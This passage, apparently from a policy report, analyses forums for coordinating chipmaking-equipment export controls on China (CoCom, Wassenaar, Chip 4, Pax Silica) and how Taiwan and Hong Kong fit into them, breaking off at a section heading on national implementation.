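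CoCom's members saw the exceptions that other governments requested, but not the applications those governments had approved as harmless. A forum for chipmaking equipment would have the same gap if its members shared only refusals or difficult cases. An etching machine just below the control threshold may look much like one just above it on paper, so a false description is most useful near the threshold. Members would therefore need to see at least some approvals for machines in that range.

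### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not directed at any country, and Russia was a founding member. Wassenaar kept common lists but dropped the veto over individual sales. Its members agree on the lists by consensus, and each makes its own licensing decisions.

Members report refusals to each other, and for the more sensitive industrial items a government is supposed to tell the others if it approves a sale that another member recently refused. This notice comes after the approval, so it can expose backfilling but not prevent it. Notices also go to all members, so a government explaining why it refused a sale to a Chinese factory would also be telling Russia.

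Russia has vetoed updates to the lists since 2022, blocking controls on emerging technologies, according to Just Security. The other members can't easily change the decision rule or remove Russia, because either step would also need consensus. Russia is itself under Western export controls, so its veto is a different problem from the slowness of a large committee. Removing Russia would make a great difference, even though going from 42 members to 41 would barely change the result of the formula above.

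The vetoes also affect the EU. Its common control list largely follows what bodies such as Wassenaar have agreed, as Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, explains in a 2026 paper on G7 coordination. The European Commission still added equipment for deposition, etching and EUV lithography to the list in September 2025. Rogowsky describes the new semiconductor items as products of international consensus, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian vetoes. Perhaps the other Wassenaar members had agreed on them informally without Russia.

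Wassenaar is still useful as a minimum. As Just Security points out, its members are free to control more than its lists require. Governments could leave older, settled items there and take newer chipmaking equipment to a smaller forum, without having to negotiate with Moscow.

### The 2023 understanding and the transatlantic council

In January 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached what Rogowsky calls a "mutual understanding" of one another's priorities instead of a formal commitment, and didn't publish its terms. This form had some clear advantages: no outside government had a veto, the negotiators could keep their plans from Chinese buyers, and neither Japan nor the Netherlands had to sign a document against China.

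The same informality makes the understanding hard to maintain. Each government can change its rules without waiting for the others, so their lists can diverge. Outsiders don't know whether the three governments compare licences, or what happens if one objects to another's sale. Secrecy also did little to shield the Dutch government from political exposure. Dutch officials worried that the Netherlands would be the only EU country openly targeting China, according to Rogowsky, and pushed for a common European approach.

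The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which began in 2021, might have provided a forum. It met roughly every six months and had a working group on export controls, where officials discussed new regulations and compared licensing practices. They made more progress on Russia than on China, because EU governments agreed about Russia but not about China. Rogowsky notes that the State Department's website shows no activity by the working group since January 2025.

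Even an active council would have had two weaknesses for this purpose. Japan wasn't a member, and the European Commission, which represented the EU, doesn't issue export licences. The council could help American and European officials understand each other's rules, but it couldn't decide whether ASML could ship a particular machine, because the Dutch government licenses those exports.

The G7 has gone further on enforcement. In September 2023 it created a group in which the seven governments and the European Commission exchange information about export control violations. A year later the group published joint guidance for companies, starting with Russia's attempts to get around sanctions and listing warning signs such as unusual shipping routes and newly created buyers. Rogowsky thinks governments could reuse these channels for technology going to China, but expects this to be harder because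 more money is at stake. Neither the Netherlands nor South Korea has its own seat in the G7, so the group is better placed to investigate evasion than to choose which machines to control.

### Chip 4

The Biden administration's Chip 4 proposal covered much more than exports. It called for the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to coordinate supply chains, subsidies and joint research. More than a year later, the four still hadn't agreed even on a preliminary meeting agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S.-Proposed Chip 4 Alliance Faces Opposition from Partners*, which relays Financial Times reporting.

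Many of the difficulties came from the plan's breadth. Joint research would have required companies to share knowledge with their closest rivals. Samsung didn't want TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the market for made-to-order chips, to learn its trade secrets. Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies had little interest in supporting research by the American chipmakers Intel and Micron. South Korea and Japan also had political disputes with each other.

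The members worried most about China's response. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, had advanced factories in China and feared they might not be able to use jointly developed technology in them. Tokyo Electron and Nikon sold a lot of equipment to Chinese customers. Kye Hyun Kyung, who ran Samsung's chip business, wanted the South Korean government to "seek understanding from China first" and then negotiate with Washington.

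South Korea did agree to take part, and senior officials from all four held a first video meeting in February 2023. In *Cross-Strait Tensions*, a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, Hu (2024) sees its membership as more a symbolic gesture towards the United States than a real attempt to contain China. Hu adds that Seoul hoped Samsung would pick up orders if customers became nervous about relying on Taiwan. The hope of new orders is a good reason to join a group on supply chains, but it would give South Korea little incentive to restrict its own sales.

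Hu also reports that almost 70 per cent of South Korea's chip exports went to mainland China and Hong Kong, and that exports to China fell for 15 months after Seoul announced its interest in the group in August 2022. The fall is weak evidence of retaliation, since the world memory chip market slumped during the same period.

Chip 4 suggests that a forum for export controls should have a narrow agenda. Governments can agree to block exports of the same etching machine without sharing any company's designs, but they may never reach that agreement if the forum takes up joint research and subsidies first.

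### Pax Silica

Pax Silica avoided this kind of deadlock by requiring very little of its members. Seven governments signed the declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described it as non-binding.

The declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published, calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" and for new links with reliable suppliers. It also promises trusted partners access to AI technology and mentions unfair trade practices, but it doesn't name China. An accompanying American fact sheet, quoted by Asia Times, states that the partnership "is not about isolating others", though Asia Times considers the declaration clearly aimed at China.

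Membership has grown quickly. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Nine signatories joined in one week in June, including the EU, the Netherlands and Germany. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were among the others due to join that week. These five may have minerals or shipping routes to offer, but they don't make chokepoint equipment.

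The Dutch signature shows that a government gives up little by joining. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Netherlands attended the launch but waited to sign until it could move together with its European partners. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, signed on 23 June while in Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. He hoped that presenting the Netherlands as a reliable partner would help convince Congress that existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

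The declaration leaves that dispute unchanged. It allows the Netherlands to discuss export controls with the other members without accepting legally binding restrictions, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) cites secure supply chains and new business for European companies as reasons for signing. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concludes that the declaration introduces no new semiconductor policies and is mainly a signal to the rest of the world.

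In November 2026, a smaller group of ten governments went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which divides future work among five working groups, one of them on technology security. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that its definition of sensitive technology includes components, know-how and production processes whose transfer could create military or economic risks. The declaration doesn't create trade bans or treaty obligations.

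A shared definition could be a first step towards a shared control list. However, neither the Netherlands nor Germany is among the ten signatories, which are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore, Australia, India, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The group includes the main suppliers of etching machines and several suppliers of measurement machines, but not the main supplier of lithography machines.

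Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The most relevant project for export controls may be PaxPass, a scheme to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. The United States committed $50 million to it, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The State Department asked for bids to build a cargo-checking platform of this kind, beginning in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract. Such a system might help customs officers spot smuggled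 chips or diverted parts, but it would not help against sales that the exporting government had licensed.

### What research on sanctions coalitions found

Political scientists have studied why some groups of countries keep up economic restrictions and others don't. Three works are particularly relevant, though only one deals mainly with export controls.

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) is a history of CoCom based on government documents and interviews. Mastanduno found that the committee worked best when the United States led by keeping the list to items with a convincing military use and by following the rules itself. CoCom weakened in the 1970s, when the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member while objecting to those of its allies. American pressure alone worked poorly when members did not agree on which goods were dangerous.

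Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) combines statistics on 99 sanctions cases since 1945 with detailed studies of several of them, including CoCom. Martin found more cooperation when an international institution had called for the sanctions. She also found more when the leading country accepted real costs, because other governments then had more reason to believe it wouldn't back out.

Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) examined why, in a database of twentieth-century sanctions, those imposed by several countries had succeeded less often than those imposed by one. Drezner tested two explanations, that coalition members fail to agree on what to demand, and that they agree at first but then drift back to trading. The results supported the second. Coalitions tended to unravel as domestic pressure grew unless they had the backing of an international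 organisation.

The original pattern may be partly a product of the data. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) used a newer and larger database and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. Drezner's explanation of why informal coalitions break down could still be right, but the pattern it was meant to explain looks less certain.

These databases also define success in a way that doesn't fit chip controls. Most sanctions are meant to win a concession, such as a change of policy, and researchers count a success when the target gives in. Equipment controls are meant to keep machines out of Chinese factories whether or not Beijing changes any policy, so a coalition could achieve its aim without winning a concession.

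The explanation for why cooperation unravels probably applies to export controls better than the success rates do. An etching company with foreign rivals has a strong reason to lobby for relief, and its government can grant it more easily if no committee will question the decision. The Dutch control on EUV machines depends less on an institution, and lithography controls have survived under a very informal arrangement since 2023.

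Mastanduno's history of CoCom is the closest match because it also concerns export controls. But CoCom's members did little trade with the Soviet bloc, whereas today's equipment makers depend heavily on Chinese customers. Members of a new committee would therefore face much more pressure from their exporters, and would probably need more reassurance that the others were complying.

American consistency is already in doubt. In July 2025 the United States dropped licence requirements on chip design software when China agreed to resume supplying rare earth magnets, and in August it approved sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, as Rogowsky recounts. Neither decision concerned chipmaking machines, but an ally considering a long and expensive equipment ban could reasonably wonder whether the United States would trade that away too.

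### Proposals for a new supplier regime

Just Security proposes a "CoCom 2.0" made up of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. It would first cover chipmaking equipment and later the rest of the semiconductor supply chain. Members would coordinate their control lists and licensing.

The STRIDE Act, a US bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026, would support the plan by directing the Secretary of State to identify a "shared set of objectives" with allies. These would cover equipment and inputs such as photoresists and specialty gases. According to Just Security, the act would effectively establish the core of the new mechanism. This seems optimistic, because Congress can order American diplomats to start negotiations but can't make another government, such as the Dutch, join a committee.

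Rogowsky suggests a "Tech Control Alliance" built around the G7. Its members would adopt common control lists, share licence data, take a joint diplomatic position, and update controls as technology changed. Shared licence data would help with the problem that Toshiba Machine exploited. But the G7 is a strange starting point for chipmaking equipment, since it includes Canada and Italy but not the Netherlands.

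Washington has also begun to write export controls into trade agreements. In October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to align with American unilateral controls and to stop their companies from backfilling, according to Rogowsky. Just Security proposes offering other partners better access to the American market in the same way. These agreements are more binding than a declaration, but the United States decides which items are controlled. Governments with strong equipment industries are unlikely to accept that. The Dutch cabinet already objects to American control over Dutch exports as an infringement of sovereignty.

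The practical objection to any new regime is that it would take too long to set up. Governments would have to agree on members, voting rules and confidentiality before they could control the export of any machines. Wassenaar took more than two years to replace CoCom, even though it inherited much of the work. The sensible way to avoid this delay is to begin with the three governments that already have an understanding and admit others later.

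Reluctance to name China is harder to overcome. Japan presented its 2023 controls as a safeguard for technology in general, and prefers to act alongside others. German officials want any control group to include countries such as India, so that it doesn't look like a Western bloc. India resists anything that resembles a Western club, according to Rogowsky. A group broad enough to satisfy German officials could therefore include members that don't want controls at all.

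A neutral text may not protect its signatories very well. The San Francisco Declaration doesn't mention China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still accused the signatories of forming "an exclusive small circle". But newspaper criticism is much milder than a ban on mineral exports, so neutral language may still be worth having.

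If a published rule applies to every destination, each government's actual policy towards China lies in its licensing decisions. Other members can't judge that policy from the rule's text, so they need to see the decisions. A committee that avoids naming China therefore needs to share more licence data than one that writes a presumption of denial for China into its rules.

Chinese retaliation raises a further difficulty. In April 2026 Beijing issued regulations that allow it to forbid companies in China from obeying foreign laws with "unjustified" reach. Just Security argues that a common regime would remove the grounds for using them, because ASML would be obeying Dutch law instead of American law. That might solve the legal problem, but China has other ways to retaliate. After it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's chips in 2023, the South Korean government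 didn't stop Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over the lost sales. A new regime would do more for its members if they promised not to profit when China retaliates against one of them.

### Which forum for which task

The evidence supports using a small committee of supplier governments for the controls themselves. It could require unanimity for exceptions, as CoCom did, but let only the countries that make an item vote on adding it to the control list. The committee would also need to share licence approvals, which CoCom did only in part. It wouldn't have to replace the other forums, some of which are better suited to related work. The ratings below are judgements, and the first row describes a committee that doesn't yet exist.

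| Form | Agreeing a common list | Acting before buyers stockpile | Comparing licences | Investigating evasion | Building supply outside China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom-style supplier committee | Strong | Fair, if it starts small | Strong, if it shares approvals | Fair | None |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Weak for new items | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Three-country understanding | Strong for whole machines, weak for parts | Fair: quick deal, slower national rules | Unknown | Unknown | None |
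| Trade and Technology Council | Weak: no Japan | Weak | Weak | Fair while active | Fair while active |
| G7 enforcement group | Weak: no Dutch seat | Weak | Weak | Strong | None |
| Chip 4 | Weak: no Netherlands | Weak | None | None | Fair, if rival companies cooperate |
| Bilateral trade agreements | Strong, but on American terms | Fair | Depends on the text | Fair | Fair |
| Pax Silica | Weak: too broad | Weak | None | Fair, if PaxPass works | Strong, if the money arrives |

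## How Taiwan and Hong Kong are placed in these groupings

Taiwan's status is awkward for a committee of supplier governments, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan's factories make about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, according to *All-In on AI* (2026), an analysis by the Stimson Center, a think tank. Its government also runs its own export controls. But Beijing claims the island, and only about a dozen states have full diplomatic relations with Taipei. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany are not among them.

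Leaving Taiwanese companies out of a ban on new chipmaking machines would weaken it only a little, despite Taiwan's large share of chip production, because Taiwan has no equivalent of ASML or Tokyo Electron. But Taiwan has other things a Chinese factory would want, including experienced engineers, used machines and spare parts. Its contract chipmakers could also make the chips for a Chinese customer. A coalition therefore needs Taiwan to apply matching controls, but doesn't need to give it a vote.

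### Four positions on Taiwan's status

Beijing holds that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic is China's only legal government. It cites the 1971 United Nations resolution that gave the People's Republic China's seat. It opposes Taiwan's membership of any organisation made up of states, but has accepted Taiwan in some economic bodies under names that don't imply statehood.

The government in Taipei, formally the Republic of China, considers itself sovereign and points out that the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. It argues that the 1971 resolution doesn't mention Taiwan and so can't have settled its status. In practice, it has often accepted another name to get a seat.

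The United States recognises the government in Beijing and "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it. It is also Taiwan's most important backer and arms supplier (Free Malaysia Today, *US calls Taiwan ‘vital partner’ after high-level tech, AI talks*, 2026). Washington and Taipei deal with each other through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. A 1979 American law extends references to foreign "countries" in other American laws to Taiwan, so the MATCH Act could presumably treat Taiwan as an allied supplier country without naming it.

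The EU also recognises only Beijing, but trades with Taiwan as a separate economy and has an office in Taipei. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, and Chinese customs responded by blocking Lithuanian goods. The EU brought a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and suspended it two years later.

Taiwanese officials describe similar pressure elsewhere. In April 2026 President Lai Ching-te cancelled a trip to Eswatini after the Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar withdrew permission for his flight. An unnamed Taiwanese security official claimed that China had threatened the three countries' debt relief and financing, according to Taipei Times' *Legislature condemns China’s obstruction* (2026). The Netherlands is much less exposed to Chinese pressure than the Seychelles, but its government already worries about retaliation over ASML and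 may not want a second dispute, over Taiwan's nameplate.

### Ways of taking part

Taiwan's position is strongest in the WTO, which admits any "separate customs territory" that controls its own foreign trade. Taiwan joined in January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, and as a full member it can vote and bring cases. It had applied to the WTO's predecessor in 1990, but the other members made it wait until China had joined. An export control committee without China could admit Taiwan under the same name without making it wait. The name would also suit the committee's work, which would deal with goods crossing customs borders.

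The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) calls its members "economies". Taiwan joined in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei", together with China and Hong Kong. Taiwan takes part in most of the forum's work, but its president can't attend the annual leaders' meeting and sends an envoy instead.

A name that Taiwan hasn't accepted can cause disputes for decades. The Asian Development Bank changed Taiwan's designation to "Taipei, China" in 1986. Forty years later, a committee of Taiwan's legislature froze nearly a quarter of Taiwan's planned 2026 contribution to the bank in protest, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature freezes part of Taiwan's ADB donation over designation* (2026).

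Guest status avoids most of these arguments because a guest does not sign anything. But it gives Taiwan no vote, and the host can withdraw the invitation before any meeting.

Representative offices can instead sign a bilateral text, which can be detailed and binding. For example, the parties to AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (February 2026) are the two offices. The text refers to "the authorities of the territory represented by" each office and defines Taiwan's territory by its WTO name. Senior officials can still attend the signing, as the US Trade Representative and Taiwan's vice premier did in this case, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

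A bilateral agreement covers only one partner, however, and Taiwan can't always get the next partner to sign. A trade framework with Canada was still unsigned in October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai calls for progress on unsigned Taiwan-Canada trade framework* (2026). Bilateral agreements have also caused legal disputes in Washington. The Biden administration argued that its first trade agreement with Taiwan could take effect without congressional approval. Congress disagreed and passed a law setting conditions, but President Biden declared some of them non-binding when he signed the law, according to the law journal note *United States and Taiwan Sign Trade Agreement*.

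Companies and research institutes can meet where governments can't. The World Semiconductor Council brings together industry associations from China, "Chinese Taipei", Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Officials hold a companion Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, whose name doesn't specify which participants are governments. Because China takes part, neither body could plan controls on China. Taiwan also sent four national research centres to a chip forum in Antwerp in September 2026, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan showcases tech capabilities at Europe chip forum* (2026). Such meetings may help companies recognise suspicious buyers, but nobody there can refuse an export licence.

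Taiwan can adopt a group's rules without joining the group. It can't join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty independently, but it follows the treaty's provisions and opens its nuclear plants to international inspectors, according to *Taiwan*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. In October 2016, 51 countries signed a declaration on exports of armed drones. Taiwan wasn't invited to sign, but its foreign ministry announced the next day that it would adhere to the declaration anyway, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan’s Role in the Global Non-Proliferation Architecture* (2016). Taiwan doesn't need permission to adopt a group's rules, but it has no say in them, and members don't have to share information with it.

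### Taiwan in Chip 4

Chip 4 was the most ambitious attempt to include Taiwan, because the American plan made Taiwan one of four equal participants. South Korea recognises Beijing, so joining an official group with Taiwan was delicate. In August 2022 South Korean officials reportedly planned to ask the others to respect the one-China principle and to keep export restrictions on China off the agenda.

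It is hard to tell how much of Seoul's hesitation was about Taiwan's status and how much was about the group's purpose. That month the Taiwanese economist Roy Lee told the Taipei Times that Washington could have negotiated with each government separately if it only wanted to bring chip production home. Lee took the four-way format as a sign that Washington might also want joint export controls to exclude China from the supply chain, and thought Taiwan should join, partly because it depends on the United States and Japan for equipment and materials. South Korea sold most of its chip exports to China, so it would have had reason to worry about such a group even without Taiwan in it.

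Taiwan's presence may also have drawn South Korea in. Hu argues that Seoul's fear of falling behind Taiwan's chip industry strongly influenced its decision to join. In early 2024, well after that decision, TSMC had 61.7 per cent of the market for made-to-order chips and Samsung had 11 per cent. These figures show how large the gap was but don't prove that it was the motive. Samsung also designs its own chips, so some potential customers see it as a competitor.

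The participants avoided the question of Taiwan's status by keeping the meetings low-key. AIT, rather than a US government department, convened the preliminary session online in September 2022 under the title "US-East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group", which names no members. The February 2023 video meeting was held between senior officials, who can exchange information about shortages but would need their ministers' approval to ban a type of export. The group doesn't appear to have met at ministerial level.

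### Taiwan in Pax Silica

The American organisers of Pax Silica were more cautious. On 11 December 2025, the day before the first summit, the State Department published a list of participants and guest contributors that left out Taiwan. But a fact sheet on the initiative's website credited Taiwan with "guest contributions", alongside the EU, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

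Chen, Wu and Gorin write in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* that a few days later a reporter from the broadcaster TaiwanPlus asked why Taiwan, the world's leading supplier of AI chips, wasn't a full member of Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, replied that Taiwan had been "at the table" for the discussions of manufacturing and semiconductors. He said Washington had not wanted to duplicate its existing economic dialogue with Taipei and needed room for "sensitive conversations" between the two sides. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan made 'essential contributions' at Pax Silica summit* (2025) reports both answers. Later that month, Helberg added that signing would depend on a "mutual coming of the minds on the text of the declaration".

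On 27 January 2026 the two sides signed a separate joint statement at that dialogue. Sean Lin (2026) reports in *Lai: Taiwan-U.S. joint statement a boost to economic security* that they agreed to "endorse the principles" of the declaration and to cooperate "in close coordination with the Pax Silica signatories". President Lai said they were also setting up working groups. Hou and Mazzetta (2026) report in *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* that Helberg called the statement a "major milestone" but gave no date for membership.

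Taipei presented the outcome as a success. In March, Lai told visiting American chip executives that the statement had given cooperation a more institutional basis, according to *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation* (Taiwan Presidential Office, 2026).

Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan was a "non-signatory participant" at the second summit, in June 2026. The EU, which like Taiwan had been a guest six months earlier, signed the declaration that week. Taiwan was also not among the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

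Helberg's point about duplication explains little, because Japan and South Korea also have economic dialogues with Washington and both signed. Other signatories may have been unwilling to sign alongside Taiwan, or Washington may not have wanted to provoke Beijing. Both explanations would fit the remark about sensitive conversations, but officials have confirmed neither.

Taiwan's exclusion from a group about chip supply looks odd. The Stimson Center calls Taiwan perhaps the most indispensable American partner in AI and semiconductors, and doubts that Washington could secure the supply chain without it. *‘We don’t talk about Taiwan’* (2026), a commentary in the Philippine activist outlet Bulatlat, makes the broader complaint that international discussion too often treats Taiwan only as an object of competition between states, which a signature alone wouldn't resolve.

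Taiwan has lost little in practice so far, since the declaration binds nobody. The bilateral talks may even have been more useful for export controls. Taiwan's economy minister, whose ministry issues export licences, led the January delegation, whereas Taiwan sent its deputy minister of digital affairs to the June summit. The January delegation also included the deputy ministers of foreign affairs, education and digital affairs, according to Taiwan's digital ministry (MODA). But Taiwan could lose more if the signatories make the declaration binding or start to share licence data within the group.

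### Matching controls from outside

Taiwan isn't in the Wassenaar Arrangement and has little prospect of joining, since any member could veto its admission. It follows the arrangement indirectly, because its list of "strategic high-tech commodities" is based on the EU's common control list. Taiwan also requires a permit to send about a dozen types of wafer-making equipment to mainland China, whether or not the machines are advanced enough for the general list.

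Taiwan keeps a separate export control list of buyers. In June 2025 it added 601 entities, including the Chinese technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, bringing the total to 10,844 companies, organisations and people. Officials drew mainly on the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Fortune's *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to combat arms proliferation and address "other national security concerns". Taiwanese companies now need a permit to sell goods to Huawei or SMIC, according to AP's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025).

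Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC years after the United States, which had listed Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the American foreign direct product rule, five years before its own government required a permit. In *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026), the Taiwanese law professor Ching-Fu Lin argues that the two governments had relied too heavily on one company's compliance with American rules. The weakness of that approach became clear when chips TSMC had made for a Chinese customer, Sophgo, were found in a Huawei product.

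There may be more gaps of this kind. A Taiwan-based researcher recommends that Taiwan review the companies Washington listed before 2022, but not adopt every American listing automatically, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Automatic adoption would be quicker and would close the gaps, but it would subject Taiwanese exporters to decisions their own government had neither made nor checked.

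The February 2026 trade agreement goes a long way towards the American list anyway. Article 5.2 would oblige Taiwan to:

- align with American export controls, including the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors, and prevent backfilling
- add measures to stop advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from being diverted to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea
- change its laws so that it can control unlisted goods on national security grounds, as well as know-how that crosses borders without any goods
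- consult the United States about restricting deals with companies on American blacklists

Each of the article's ten paragraphs places its obligations on Taiwan. A later article allows the United States to consider Taiwan's cooperation when applying its own export controls. The United States may have some concessions to offer, since it left Taiwan off the list of countries exempted from its December 2024 equipment rules. Under the first paragraph of the earlier article, Taiwan is also expected to work "through existing multilateral export control regimes", which is difficult because those regimes don't admit it.

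Taiwan has made some progress. In March the agreement still needed the legislature's approval, Ching-Fu Lin noted. In November the economy ministry was planning to align Taiwan's rules with the US foreign direct product rule, to keep Taiwan from becoming a transit point for restricted goods (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*). The government has also moved to introduce five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers to China (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*).

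If Taiwan carries all this out, its controls will probably match American ones more closely than the controls of some Pax Silica signatories do. But Taiwan has promised to follow the American rules where Dutch or Japanese rules differ from them, and it has no forum for discussing those differences with the Netherlands or Japan.

### Hong Kong

Like Taiwan, Hong Kong is a WTO member and a separate customs territory, but with Beijing's approval. The Basic Law, the city's constitution since 1997, provides for that status and for the name "Hong Kong, China".

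For more than two decades, the United States also treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China in its export rules, so companies could send some controlled goods there without the licence they would have needed for Shanghai. A 1992 law had called for this treatment to continue after Britain handed Hong Kong to China. The law also supported the city's access to technologies under CoCom control, as long as Hong Kong protected them from improper use or export.

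The Trump administration ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under US export controls in 2020, when Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. On 29 June the Commerce Department suspended the exceptions that favoured Hong Kong, citing the risk that sensitive technology would reach China's military or its security ministry. An executive order in July ended separate treatment in many other areas. In December the department stopped listing Hong Kong as a separate destination in its rules, so exporters now need the same licence for Hong Kong as for the mainland.

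Hong Kong's government protested that the city was still a separate customs territory. It won a related case in December 2022, when a WTO panel found that the United States had broken trade rules by requiring "China" as the origin label on Hong Kong goods. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which has no judges, so the dispute remains unresolved. Even a final victory would not restore the old export rules, because the case was about labels.

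The MATCH Act also counts Hong Kong with China. Besides affecting shipments to the city, this presumably means, for example, that a chip plant in China with a Hong Kong parent company would not qualify for the bill's exemption for foreign-owned plants.

The main argument for treating Hong Kong as part of China is that its officials have no duty to help enforce allied export controls. The city has its own licensing system and enforces UN sanctions, but it doesn't enforce the sanctions of individual governments. If a trading company there bought a vacuum pump and sold it to SMIC, American blacklists would give Hong Kong customs officers no reason to stop it. Equipment makers lose few sales from this treatment because the city has few chip factories.

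Allied governments differ in how far they restrict exports to Hong Kong. EU members agreed in July 2020 to scrutinise and limit exports of certain sensitive equipment for use in Hong Kong, but they continued to treat the city as a separate customs territory. Such differences matter mostly for parts and small machines, since a buyer could easily forward a crate of valves from Hong Kong.

### Choices for a new forum

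A forum that restricts exports to "China" has to define which places that covers. The clearest solution is to list mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau as destinations without mentioning sovereignty. Every member's controls would then cover the same territory, which would clearly exclude Taiwan. But a government that still treats Hong Kong separately would have to change its policy and might face a complaint from Beijing. If members can't agree on the list, they could at least require the same licence for parts and equipment going to Hong Kong as for those going to the mainland.

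Taiwan's place is a harder choice. The ratings below are judgements about a supplier committee that doesn't yet exist.

| Arrangement | Taiwan's say over the control list | Sees other members' licence decisions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member under its WTO name | Vote | Yes | Some governments may refuse to join |
| Committee of licensing agencies | Vote | Yes | Agencies can't settle political disputes |
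| Standing guest | Can speak | If members agree | Members can withdraw the invitation |
| Parallel agreement with Washington | Through Washington only | American ones at most | Others rely on Washington to pass on information |
| Matching without an agreement | None | No | Rules may lag or drift apart |

The proposals from Just Security and The Diplomat would both make Taiwan a full member. Taiwan would then be answerable to the whole group, and cautious governments could use its WTO name, which Beijing has accepted elsewhere. However, Taiwan's membership in a security committee directed at China would provoke Beijing much more than its membership in a trade body that includes China. If Taiwan's seat kept the Netherlands or Germany out, the committee would lose far more control over equipment than it gained.

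A committee of agencies could reduce that risk. Taiwan's financial intelligence unit already belongs to one such body, the Egmont Group, where national units exchange confidential information about money laundering. Licensing offices could similarly share information about applications to export etching machines, without their foreign ministries signing an agreement. Ministers would still have to approve a new ban, so this arrangement is better for comparing licences than for deciding what to control.

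Guest status and a parallel agreement are the easiest arrangements to set up, since both already exist in some form. Taiwan would also give up less under them than it might seem. If only the countries that make an item vote on controlling it, Taiwan would seldom vote on lithography or etching machines even as a full member. It needs information more than a vote, because a Taiwanese licensing officer who doesn't know that Japan has just refused a buyer may approve the same buyer's order for used machines or parts.

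If the members can't accept Taiwan even as a guest, it can fall back on matching their controls without any agreement. This works reasonably well for published lists, as Taiwan's use of the EU list suggests, but badly for export licence refusals, which governments keep confidential. The most useful first step would therefore be a channel for sending refusals to Taipei. AIT and TECRO could handle the American ones under the existing trade agreement, while Japan and the Netherlands could use their own offices in Taipei.

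## Writing the same controls into different national laws

The January 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had no legal force, so the Dutch and Japanese governments each had to write rules under their own laws. Their lists now cover many of the machines on the American list. The rules differ more in how officials decide licence applications, whether it matters what the buyer's factory makes, and who may repair machines already in China.

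### From an understanding to published rules

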